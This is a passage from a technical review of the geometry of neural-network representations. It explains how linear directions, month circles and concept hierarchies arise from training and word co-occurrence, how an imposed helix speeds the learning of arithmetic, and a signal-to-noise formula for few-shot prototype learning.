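| Assumption | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
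| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scale (onion) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the onion method works on the two smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks are too small to give every symbol in every position its own direction, which would take around 300 directions. The larger networks do have separate subspaces. The onion method also works on them, probably because it can approximate the way they store symbols, so its success alone does not show how a network stores them.

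This refutes the claim that neural networks always give each variable its own subspace. It is weaker evidence about language models, because an onion allows access only in a fixed order, which suits repeating a list but few other tasks, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for one in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They point out that language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, so the same pressure could exist there. Linear probes and rotated subspaces would not reveal such a code.

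## Why training produces these shapes

The directions and circles in a language model develop as it learns to predict the next token, without anyone designing them. There are two main accounts of how this happens. The first is about the training procedure. The softmax and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, might turn concepts into directions whatever the text is about. Alternatively, the geometry may come from the text itself. Words with related meanings appear near each other more often than chance would predict, and training may copy that pattern into the vectors.

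### Directions from softmax and gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats language as a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. It assumes that each combination of values has its own token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open, and the odds of the open concepts depend only on the fixed ones. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royal but leaves female open, so the model has to learn the odds of "queen" against "king".

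Suppose the model learns the same odds of female to male for every word pair, in every context that leaves the sex open. This would be correct if the concepts were statistically independent. By the softmax formula, each such context, with activation h, then satisfies

$$h\cdot\big(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})\big) \;=\; \log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})} \;=\; h\cdot\big(u(\text{woman})-u(\text{man})\big)$$

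The two displacements can therefore differ only in directions that none of these activations use.

Real text rarely has such uniform odds, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about contexts that do fix the sex. There, words of the wrong sex have a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero, by making a dot product larger and larger, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the displacement, and its direction settles as it grows. For example, let the activation be (1, 0) in all female contexts and (0, 1) in all male ones. A displacement v = (v₁, v₂) from a male word to its female partner then has the loss

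$$e^{-v_1} + e^{v_2}$$

Gradient descent raises v₁ and lowers v₂, the coordinates of the difference between two word vectors, and both changes slow over time. If "queen" minus "king" starts at (2, 0) and "woman" minus "man" at (0, 3), the two differences start out perpendicular. After 1,000 units of training (number of steps times step size), both are at about (6.9, −6.9), so they are nearly parallel.

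Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between such displacements approaches 1 when the activations stay fixed. If the activations are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the displacement between female and male contexts turns toward the same direction too. Many sets of angles give the same predictions at the last layer, but gradient descent reaches some more easily than others, which may be why ordinary cosines are often informative.

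Right angles follow from a similar argument. If fixing one concept leaves the odds of another unchanged, the resulting change in the activation is perpendicular to the other concept's displacement. In simulations with three to seven random concepts, displacements for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00. Displacements for different concepts were nearly perpendicular even when the concepts were statistically dependent, so a right angle would be poor evidence of independence even if this model of language were correct.

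The researchers also compared LLaMA-2's activations for French and Spanish versions of the same passages. The displacement between these activations aligned better with the displacement between French and Spanish tokens than with those for unrelated concepts, though less closely than in the simulations.

Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, like the theorems of Park and colleagues. It also covers only concepts with two values, so it doesn't explain the circle of months. Softmax and gradient descent alone cannot explain why only some relations are linear, because they are the same for every relation in a language model.

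### From word counts to coordinates

The statistical account begins with word2vec, which learns only from which words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence matrix compares the first with the product of the other two:

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \;\approx\; \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

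An entry is 0 if two words meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they meet three times as often.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec and expressed the final vectors in terms of corpus statistics alone. In essence, training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate the matrix entry for those words. Suppose four words had these entries:

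| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| queen | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| man | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| woman | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1), which is positive for the royal words, gives (4, 4, −4, −4), so the eigenvalue is 4. The list (1, −1, 1, −1), which is positive for the male words, has an eigenvalue of 2. The other two eigenvalues are zero.

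If each eigenvector φ is scaled to length 1, any symmetric matrix is a sum over its eigenvectors:

$$M^*_{ij} = \sum_\mu \lambda_\mu\,\phi_\mu(i)\,\phi_\mu(j)$$

When no eigenvalue is negative, the right-hand side is the dot product of two word vectors, with coordinates √λ_μ φ_μ(i) for word i and √λ_μ φ_μ(j) for word j. The coordinates of "king" are √4 × ½ = 1 and √2 × ½ ≈ 0.71. A model with too few dimensions for the whole sum best approximates the matrix by keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the strongest patterns of co-occurrence become the main axes of the word vectors.

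### Parallelograms, circles and maps

In this example "king" is at (1, 0.71), "queen" at (1, −0.71), "man" at (−1, 0.71) and "woman" at (−1, −0.71). "King" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" both equal (2, 0), so the four words form the parallelogram behind the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen". The parallelogram appears because each entry of the matrix is the sum of two numbers. The first is 1 if the two words agree on royalty and −1 if they don't, and the second is 0.5 if they agree on sex and −0.5 if they don't.

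*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives such sums from the single assumption that each attribute multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by its own factor, whatever their other attributes are. Taking the logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum. With d binary attributes, the matrix of logarithms then has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and every parallelogram is exact, however weak an attribute's effect. Without the logarithm, additional eigenvectors represent products of attributes and spoil the analogies as the number of dimensions grows. Vectors built from the logarithms also gave more correct answers to analogies on Wikipedia text than vectors built from the raw co-occurrence ratios.

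The assumption seems reasonable for plurals, because making a noun plural probably changes the words that appear around it in much the same way for most nouns. But no attribute that separates a fox from its den also separates a bee from its hive, which may be why word vectors failed completely on animals and their shelters.

Months differ by degree. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together on Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write the matrix entry as C(i − j), where C is the same for a gap forwards or backwards. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave gives

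$$\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi(i-s)}{12} \;=\; \Big[\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi s}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

because the sine terms for s and −s cancel. The wave comes back rescaled, so it is an eigenvector. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and two equally long axes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, make a circle. Waves with two or more cycles a year are eigenvectors too. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap, their eigenvalues are smaller, and they add ripples to the circle. This would explain why the circle of months in Mistral 7B also bends through a third dimension.

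Years do not wrap around, so their waves do not fit a whole number of cycles and the curve has two ends. For places, the waves run across a map. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, and computed the slowest waves across the 48 contiguous states. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors and in a large language model. A few slow waves can add up to an approximately straight slope, which is why a linear probe can estimate a year or a latitude from a few components.

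This account fits poorly with an earlier result from Modell and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 places recent years much further apart than older ones. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between two years, neighbouring years would all be equally far apart.

The circle can form without sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-month entries from the Wikipedia matrix and kept 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. The order survives because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing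 144 entries hardly affects them.

### The organism tree

WordNet's hierarchy is a tree, and in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart apply the same method to it. They found that the average co-occurrence of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the tree. For organisms, the fitted curve at a distance of d steps is

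$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

Take a tree of seven words, in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". An entry of the matrix is 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for "plant" and "tree", 0.17 for "flower" and "tree", and 0.01 for "flower" and "fish". These are the leading eigenvectors:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Positive | Negative | Zero |
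|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | all seven words | none | none |
| 2 | 2.71 | plant, flower, tree | animal, bird, fish | organism |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | bird; flower | fish; tree | all others |

The symmetry of the tree explains these patterns. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged. A list that is positive on one branch and equally negative on the other therefore keeps that form when the matrix multiplies it. The two branches' contributions cancel at "organism" because it is equally far from both. The same argument applies to birds and fish within the animal branch.

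The eigenvalue for birds against fish is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The eigenvalue for plants against animals is larger because that split involves six words, and the words on each side reinforce one another. Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular binary tree, broad divisions always come before the corresponding divisions further down, provided co-occurrence falls with distance. Components 3 and 4 have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of the two fits equally well, and real data may show mixtures of the two splits.

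To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and measured how much the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted one. For word2vec, the overlap was well above the shuffled-word baseline, both for organisms and for many other hierarchies. This mainly confirms that tree distance predicts co-occurrence, because they computed the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B are a more independent test, because they come from training on next-token prediction. They also matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did, with or without whitening.

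This result changes how to interpret the right angles between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child. Park and colleagues derived these angles from how steering should work. Nava and Wyart built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and found approximately the same right angles. The hierarchy in Gemma's vectors is therefore real, unlike the polytopes, which also appear for nonsense categories. But it is not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though the model may still use it.

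### Where pairwise counts fall short

Word2vec learns from pairs of words, while a language model predicts a token from everything before it. The two are related because many contexts share likely next words. According to *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), earlier work attributes the common geometry of different contexts' activations to this shared distribution. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes concepts as principal components of the data's statistics that emerge during next-token training. The statistics and the objective can thus be parts of one explanation, in which the vectors acquire the text's pattern through training on the objective.

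Attention limits how much co-occurrence counts can explain. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged how much each token attends to each other token over a corpus. They used these averages, together with the input vectors and the model's own perceptrons, to reproduce how each token's average activation changes from layer to layer in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. Co-occurrence counts correlate strongly with average attention but predicted these changes less well.

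Early in training, replacing every attention head in three Pythia models with its average did not increase the loss. It began to do so at about the time the models started copying patterns from their context. Simple statistics may therefore explain most of a model's behavior early in training but less of it later. For example, Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. A theory with one fixed vector per word cannot explain this change.

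### Which relations become linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some facts have a linear representation and others do not. Their test allows more than a displacement. For a relation such as country and largest city, they look for a matrix W and a vector b that turn the subject's activation s, in a middle layer, into the final activation o from which the model predicts the answer:

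$$o \approx W s + b$$

If W leaves the subject's activation s unchanged, the map Ws + b adds the same displacement b to every subject. W and b were estimated from eight examples and used to edit the subject's activation, for instance so that the model outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument. The score is the share of these edits that succeed.

Across the relations, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject occurred and 0.59 for the object. Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. This held whether the model reached that count early or late in training. Lee and colleagues cite country and capital as a typical linear relation,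 and company and chief executive as one for which the study found no linear representation.

A model can recall a fact without representing it in this linear form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

The finding supports the statistical account, since the objective is the same for every relation. But it is a correlation, and Merullo and colleagues say a causal claim would require retraining models on altered text, which was too expensive. Frequent relations may also be simpler. For example, countries change their capitals less often than companies change their chief executives.

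### Supplying a helix during training

If word statistics produce these shapes, a shape could exist before the model uses it. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) reports this in OLMo-2-7B. The geometry of numbers, months and hours reached half its final strength by 21 billion training tokens. The ability to answer questions such as "What month is three months after March?" took 84 billion or 630 billion tokens to reach half its final level, depending on the domain.

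They then imposed a shape during training to test whether it helps. They added a second loss that compares the dot products between the activations for different numbers with the dot products between the matching points on a helix. This helix has several periods, like the one found in trained models. The loss is low only if the activations form that helix with each number at its matching point, but the helix can have any orientation and size.

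In the main experiment, small models were trained from scratch on 300 million tokens, 2% of them from addition problems with numbers up to 999. The extra loss was active only from 5% to 40% of the way through training. The table shows accuracy on new problems, averaged over all of training so that models that learned faster score higher. Each version used its own best learning rate.

| Parameters | Without helix | With helix |
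|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

When 7% of the tokens were arithmetic, all the models learned to add, but those with the helix reached 90% accuracy about four times sooner than those without it. Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned an early version of OLMo-2-7B on 7,000 additions of two-digit numbers. With the helix, it reached 50% accuracy after 900 steps instead of 4,150, and 90% accuracy about five times sooner.

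A helix with the numbers in shuffled positions gave no benefit in the 53-million-parameter model, and when the data contained more arithmetic, the shuffled helix lowered average accuracy by 23.6 points. The benefit therefore comes from the arrangement of the numbers, not from the additional loss. The helix also has to suit the task. When one OLMo-2-7B checkpoint learned three operations together, the helix raised accuracy by 13.0 points for addition and 18.9 for subtraction but lowered it by 11.8 for multiplication. The helix slightly harmed models that could already add well.

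This is causal evidence that the shape helps a model learn addition, but it doesn't show that the helix is uniquely helpful. OLMo-2 treats every number up to 999 as one token, so the model has to learn that 47 consists of four tens and seven units. A target with a separate circle for each digit worked almost as well as the helix, averaging 84.9% accuracy against 88.2%. Splitting numbers into digits in the input, with no imposed geometry, let a model reach 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner, and adding the helix brought little further gain.

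## A formula for the error of learning from few examples

The helix sped up learning in networks whose weights were still changing. The effect of geometry is easier to calculate when the weights are frozen and the learner only has to tell two new categories apart, such as coatis and numbats, from a few photographs of each. For this case, Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the share of new photographs the learner will misclassify. It uses the centres of the two clouds of activations and their spread in each direction.

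### Describing a cloud by its centre and radii

Sorscher and colleagues call the cloud of activations for all examples of a category its concept manifold, and the average of the cloud its centroid. The centroid of concept a is x_a. The covariance matrix Σ_a describes the spread around it. This matrix has principal axes, perpendicular directions along which the deviations from the centroid are uncorrelated. The radius R_i is the standard deviation along the i-th axis. Adding up the squared radii gives the average squared distance of an example from the centroid:

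$$R_a^2 = \sum_i R_i^2$$

Many of the axes may have tiny radii, so the number of axes says little about how many directions matter. The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions that takes this into account:

$$D_a = \frac{\big(\sum_i R_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i R_i^4}$$

If k axes have equal radii and the rest have zero radius, D is k. With squared radii of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, D is 64/20 = 3.2 rather than 5, because one axis is longer than the others. For the toy cloud of dogs, which has squared radii of 4.5 and 0.5, D is only 1.2, so the cloud is close to a line.

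The 2022 article gives two versions of this formula. Its methods section uses sums, as above. Its main text defines R² as the mean of the squared radii over all N axes and puts the square of that mean in the numerator. For a cloud that spreads equally along all 2,048 axes of ResNet50's last layer, the first version gives a dimension of 2,048 and the second gives 1/2,048, so the sums must be right.

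### Comparing two distances

Prototype learning averages the m examples of each concept and assigns a test item to the nearer average, or prototype. For a test item x of concept a, the answer is correct if x is further from the prototype of b than from the prototype of a, which means that

$$h = \tfrac12\|x-\bar x_b\|^2 - \tfrac12\|x-\bar x_a\|^2 > 0$$

Let d = x_a − x_b be the displacement between the centroids. The test item differs from its centroid by some deviation e, and each prototype misses its own centroid by the average deviation of its m examples, ē_a or ē_b. Multiplying out gives

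$$h = \tfrac12\|d\|^2 + \tfrac12\big(\|\bar e_b\|^2-\|\bar e_a\|^2\big) + e\cdot\bar e_a + d\cdot e - d\cdot\bar e_b - e\cdot\bar e_b$$

The four dot products average out to zero, because the deviations are independent and have no preferred sign. Averaging m examples reduces the expected squared deviation from R² to R²/m. The mean of h is therefore

$$\tfrac12\Big[\|d\|^2 + \frac{R_b^2-R_a^2}{m}\Big]$$

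Three of the dot products usually cause most of the fluctuation around this mean:

| Term | What varies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| e · ē_a | How far the test item and the examples of a deviate in the same direction | Σ R_i⁴ / m |
| d · ē_b | How far the examples of b deviate along the line between the centroids | dᵀΣ_b d / m |
| d · e | How far the test item deviates along that line | dᵀΣ_a d |

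Dividing h by R_a² makes every quantity independent of the units. The first variance then becomes 1/(D_a m), which works only if the participation ratio uses sums. The other quantities are

$$S = \frac{\|d\|^2}{R_a^2},\qquad B = \frac{R_b^2}{R_a^2}-1,\qquad O_a = \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma_a d}{R_a^4},\qquad O_b = \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma_b d}{R_a^4}$$

They are the signal, the bias and the two signal-noise overlaps. Half the signal and bias, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

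$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\;\frac{S + B/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m} + \dfrac{O_b}{m} + O_a}}$$

In high dimensions, h is a sum of many small contributions, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. The error is the chance that it falls below zero:

$$\text{error}_a = H(\text{SNR}_a),\qquad H(x) = \int_x^\infty \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt$$

A ratio of 0 gives an error of 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 16%, 2 gives 2.3% and 3 gives 0.13%.

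The article divides the overlap of b by b's radius in one place, but the derivation requires a's radius throughout. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) uses a's radius. The two choices give the same result when both clouds have the same radius.

### Putting in numbers

A signal of 1 means that the centroids are as far apart as a typical example is from its own centroid. The overlap O_a is the signal multiplied by the share of a's variance that lies along the line between the centroids. When the signal is 1, an overlap of 0.01 means that 1% of a's variance lies along that line. The table uses a signal of 1 and sets both overlaps to 0.01.

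| Dimension of a | Examples of each | Squared radius of b | SNR | Error on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | same as a | 2.27 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1 | same as a | 1.07 | 14% |
| 35 | 5 | same as a | 3.76 | 0.009% |
| 5 | 5 | same as a | 2.19 | 1.4% |
| 35 | 1 | half of a | 1.13 | 13% |
| 35 | 5 | half of a | 3.38 | 0.04% |

The first row, for example, is 0.5 divided by the square root of 1/35 + 0.01 + 0.01, which is 0.22.

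Dimension matters because the learner compares the test item with particular examples. The dot product of two deviations from the same cloud, divided by R², is typically about 1/√D, like the cosine between random vectors in D dimensions. That is 0.17 for 35 dimensions and 0.45 for 5. A coati photograph in a high-dimensional cloud is about equally far from every other coati photograph, so it matters little which one the learner saw. The choice matters more in a low-dimensional cloud, where the example can lie on the far side of the centroid from the test item. Averaging more examples also makes the result depend less on which ones the learner saw.

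The overlap depends partly on dimension. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) gives 1/D as the upper limit on the overlap, where D is the dimension. When the signal is 1, this limit holds if the cloud spreads equally along all its axes, but the limit is 1/√D if one axis is longer than the rest. For 35 dimensions, that is 0.17 instead of 0.03.

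The quantities in the formula tend to change together in networks. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) applied the formula to concepts that are rules, such as "all the objects have the same shape". Each network was given one row of pictures that followed a rule and had to choose which of two other rows followed the same rule. This is one-shot learning with the first row as the test item and the two choices as prototypes. The formula's predictions closely matched the errors on unseen rules in four kinds of network. In the most accurate one, training lowered the dimension and raised the overlap relative to the signal, but it also increased the signal greatly, and the net effect was an improvement.

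### Why errors are asymmetric

In the fifth row of the table, only the other concept has changed. Its cloud has become more compact, yet the error on a has risen from 1.2% to 13%. (If b shrank evenly in all directions, its overlap would halve too, and the error would be 12%.)

The average squared distances explain this. Let R_a² and the squared distance between the centroids both be 1. The average squared distance between a test item of a and an example of a is 2, because both deviate from the centroid. The test item's average squared distance from an example of b is 1 + 1 + R_b², which is 3 if the clouds are equally large and 2.5 if b's squared radius is half as large. The smaller radius of b therefore reduces the margin for a from 1 to 0.5. A test item of b has an average squared distance of 1 from an example of b and 2.5 from an example of a, so its margin is 1.5. The formula then gives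 an error below 0.001% on b, compared with 13% on a.

The learner thus tends to assign items of the more varied concept to the more compact one. If the centroids are close enough together, the error on the varied concept exceeds 50%, which is worse than guessing. This happens when

$$S < \frac{1}{m}\Big(1-\frac{R_b^2}{R_a^2}\Big)$$

More examples reduce the error by moving the prototypes closer to the centroids. With five examples of each concept, the error on a is 0.04%. A learner that knew the two radii could correct the bias immediately by moving the boundary, but a single example contains no information about a radius. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that people might use concepts they already know to estimate how much a new concept varies.

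### Terms missing from the short formula

The formula above omits some fluctuations in h. One is the dot product e · ē_b, which matters if the two clouds vary in the same directions, as the clouds for two breeds of dog might if pose and lighting affect both alike. Its variance, after division by R_a⁴, is tr(Σ_aΣ_b)/(m R_a⁴), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is about 1/(Nm) for equally large clouds with random orientations, which is negligible in a layer with 2,048 numbers, but it rises to 1/(Dm) for clouds with the same covariance matrix, as large as the dimension term. St-Yves and colleagues include this variance in their version of the formula.

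The other missing fluctuations come from the squared lengths ‖ē_a‖² and ‖ē_b‖². Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* lists their variances, which fall as 1/m². With one example of each concept, these variances vanish if all examples of a concept are equally far from its centroid, and add 1/(2D) for each concept if the clouds are Gaussian with equal radii.

In the first row of the table, adding the variances for squared lengths in Gaussian clouds raises the one-shot error from 1.2% to 3.6%. If the clouds also have the same covariance matrix, the error rises to 6.2%. The short formula therefore underestimates the error of one-shot learning between similar concepts. With five examples, both corrections raise the error from 0.009% to 0.07%, which rarely matters in practice.

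### What remains with unlimited examples

As m grows, the prototypes approach the centroids, and every term divided by m disappears. The variation of the test items along the line between the centroids remains:

$$\text{SNR}_a(m\to\infty) = \frac{S}{2\sqrt{O_a}} = \frac{\|d\|/2}{\sigma_a}$$

Here σ_a is the standard deviation of cloud a along that line, and ‖d‖/2 is the distance from the centroid to the boundary. With an overlap of 0.01, the ratio is 5 and the error is about 3 in 10 million. With an overlap of 0.1, the ratio is 1.6 and the error stays at 5.7%, however many examples the learner sees. The error can persist even if some flat boundary separates the two clouds perfectly, because the averages contain no information about the direction in which a cloud is stretched.

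The noise from the choice of examples equals the noise from overlap at m = 1/(D_a O_a), which Kishida calls the crossover. In the worked example, the crossover comes at about 3 examples for 35 dimensions and 20 examples for 5 dimensions. Beyond it, more examples bring diminishing returns.

The predicted error also depends on how the radius is normalised. Kishida defined the radius by the mean and predicted an error of 16% with unlimited examples for one set of simulated ten-dimensional clouds. The simulated errors kept falling below this prediction, and Kishida attributes the gap to a correction for finite dimension. Defining the radius by the sum instead makes the overlap ten times smaller and lowers the predicted limit to about 0.08%.

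Research on networks trained without labels also arrived at this quantity. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines a directional variance, V, as the variance along the line between two centres divided by their squared distance. The limiting ratio above equals 1/(2√V). The paper proves an upper bound on the few-shot error that can be low even if the total spread is large, as long as the directional variance is very small. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds that training does not directly reward such networks for reducing their total spread. For example, the representations of two crops of the same picture may be far apart, but this does no harm if they differ in a direction that doesn't separate the classes.

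Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested the role of alignment using the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model, for the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. A classifier that compared each image with all 1,000 centroids was right 85.5% of the time. They then rotated each category's cloud randomly around its own centroid, which changes neither the cloud's size nor the distances between centroids, and accuracy rose to 100%. The errors had therefore come from the orientation of the clouds. Among 89 categories with nearly the same relative radius, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%, so size alone was a poor guide to accuracy.

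### Prototypes made from words

A learner can also obtain a prototype from the name of a concept, without any photographs. Sorscher and colleagues took GloVe vectors for the names of the 1,000 categories in ResNet50's training data. They fitted a map, consisting of a rotation, a shift and a single scaling factor, that brought these vectors as close as possible to the centroids of the matching image clouds. Applying the map to the words "coati" and "numbat" gave them two prototypes, y_a and y_b. Since these are fixed, only the test item varies, and the same derivation gives

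$$\text{SNR}_a^{\text{zero-shot}} = \frac12\;\frac{\|x_a-y_b\|^2-\|x_a-y_a\|^2}{\sqrt{(y_a-y_b)^{\top}\,\Sigma_a\,(y_a-y_b)}}$$

The numerator measures how much closer the centroid of a is to the right prototype than to the wrong one. The denominator is the standard deviation of the cloud's scores on the readout y_a − y_b. If the prototypes coincide with the centroids, the formula reduces to the limit for unlimited examples.

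The word prototypes were typically further from the true centroids than single photographs were, yet they classified slightly better, with 93.4% accuracy against 92.0%. To see how this is possible, suppose both prototypes miss their centroids by the same distance g, in directions perpendicular to each other and to the line between the centroids. The numerator is then ‖d‖² + g² − g² = ‖d‖², the same as if the prototypes were the true centroids. The misses only tilt the readout, which reduces accuracy only if the cloud varies in those directions. A coati photograph necessarily misses the centroid in a direction in which coati photographs vary, but a word prototype may miss it in a direction in which they hardly vary. Sorscher and colleagues found that the clouds vary less along the readouts derived from words. With two photographs of each concept, the photographs classified better than the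 words, because averaging reduces their noise.

Words and photographs can also be combined. *Project and Mix* (2026) does this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The average of m photographs has no systematic error, but its expected squared distance from the centroid is R²/m. A text prototype has a fixed squared distance g². If the learner gives the photographs a weight λ and the text a weight 1 − λ, the expected squared distance is smallest at

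$$\lambda = \frac{g^2}{g^2 + R^2/m}$$

If g² is half of R², a single photograph should get a third of the weight, and five photographs together should get 71%. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) uses this type of estimate, replacing the unknown g² with a value computed from the distance between the text prototype and the average photograph. But as the word prototypes show, the point closest to the centroid doesn't always give the fewest errors.

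### Reading only some of the neurons

A neuron in the brain receives input from only a fraction of the neurons in another area, and an experimenter can record only some of them. Sorscher and colleagues treat the M available numbers as random mixtures of the full activation. Projecting a cloud into fewer dimensions makes unrelated deviations overlap more by chance, which adds 1/M to the inverse of the dimension:

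$$\frac{1}{D(M)} = \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac1M, \qquad \text{SNR}(M) = \frac{\text{SNR}_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + D_\infty/M}}$$

The symbol ∞ marks the values for an unlimited number of neurons. The second equation follows from the first if the dimension term is the main source of noise. With 200 neurons, a true dimension of 35 is measured as 30, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 8%. This raises the one-shot error in the worked example from 1.2% to 1.8%. With only 35 neurons, the error would be 5.4%. The reduction in signal-to-noise ratio therefore depends on the number of neurons relative to the dimension of the clouds, however large the whole network is.

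Too few images also distort the estimates. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) shows that random errors make the distance between two estimated centres too large on average, and corrects for this. With P images of each concept and equal radii, the measured signal is S + 2/P. A true signal of 1 would appear as 1.4 with 5 images and as 1.004 with 500, the number Sorscher and colleagues used. Someone with only five photographs of a coati therefore cannot reliably compute the error in advance. The formula is more useful for explaining why some concepts are easier to learn than others, using many images of each.

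In brain recordings, responses to the same picture vary between presentations, and this noise also distorts the measurements. In simulations by St-Yves and colleagues, it raised the estimated dimension but lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, so a higher measured dimension does not always mean a better representation.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Li and colleagues explain that approximating each cloud by an ellipsoid suffices because the prototype learner's boundary depends only on averages. The mean of h and the three main noise terms depend only on the centroids and covariance matrices, whatever the clouds' shapes. Shape matters in the last step, which converts the signal-to-noise ratio into an error by assuming that h is normally distributed. For example, if "crane" covers both birds and machines, its cloud may consist of two clumps, and h may have two peaks instead of the single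 peak of a normal distribution.

The normal distribution is most plausible in high dimensions, so the formula can be less accurate for the low-dimensional toy dogs and cats. For one-shot learning, it predicts an error of 12.7% on dogs. The learner makes 8 mistakes across all 64 combinations of a test dog, an example dog and an example cat, or 12.5%, so the prediction happens to be very good. With the true centroids, however, the formula predicts an error of 4.9%, while the learner makes no mistakes on the four dogs. Real clouds can deviate in the other direction. Avidan and colleagues found heavy tails, meaning more extreme examples than a normal distribution would produce, and had to adjust the radius in their theory to compensate. A predicted error such as 0.009% depends on the far tail of the distribution, so it is safer to read it as "almost none" than as a precise rate.

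The examples also have to be independent. Five frames from one video of a coati provide less information than five photographs of different coatis. *Robust Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2026) works out the effect for overlapping segments of sensor data. If every pair of examples has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

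where σ² is the variance of a single example. With a correlation of 0.1, five examples are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number is worth only ten.

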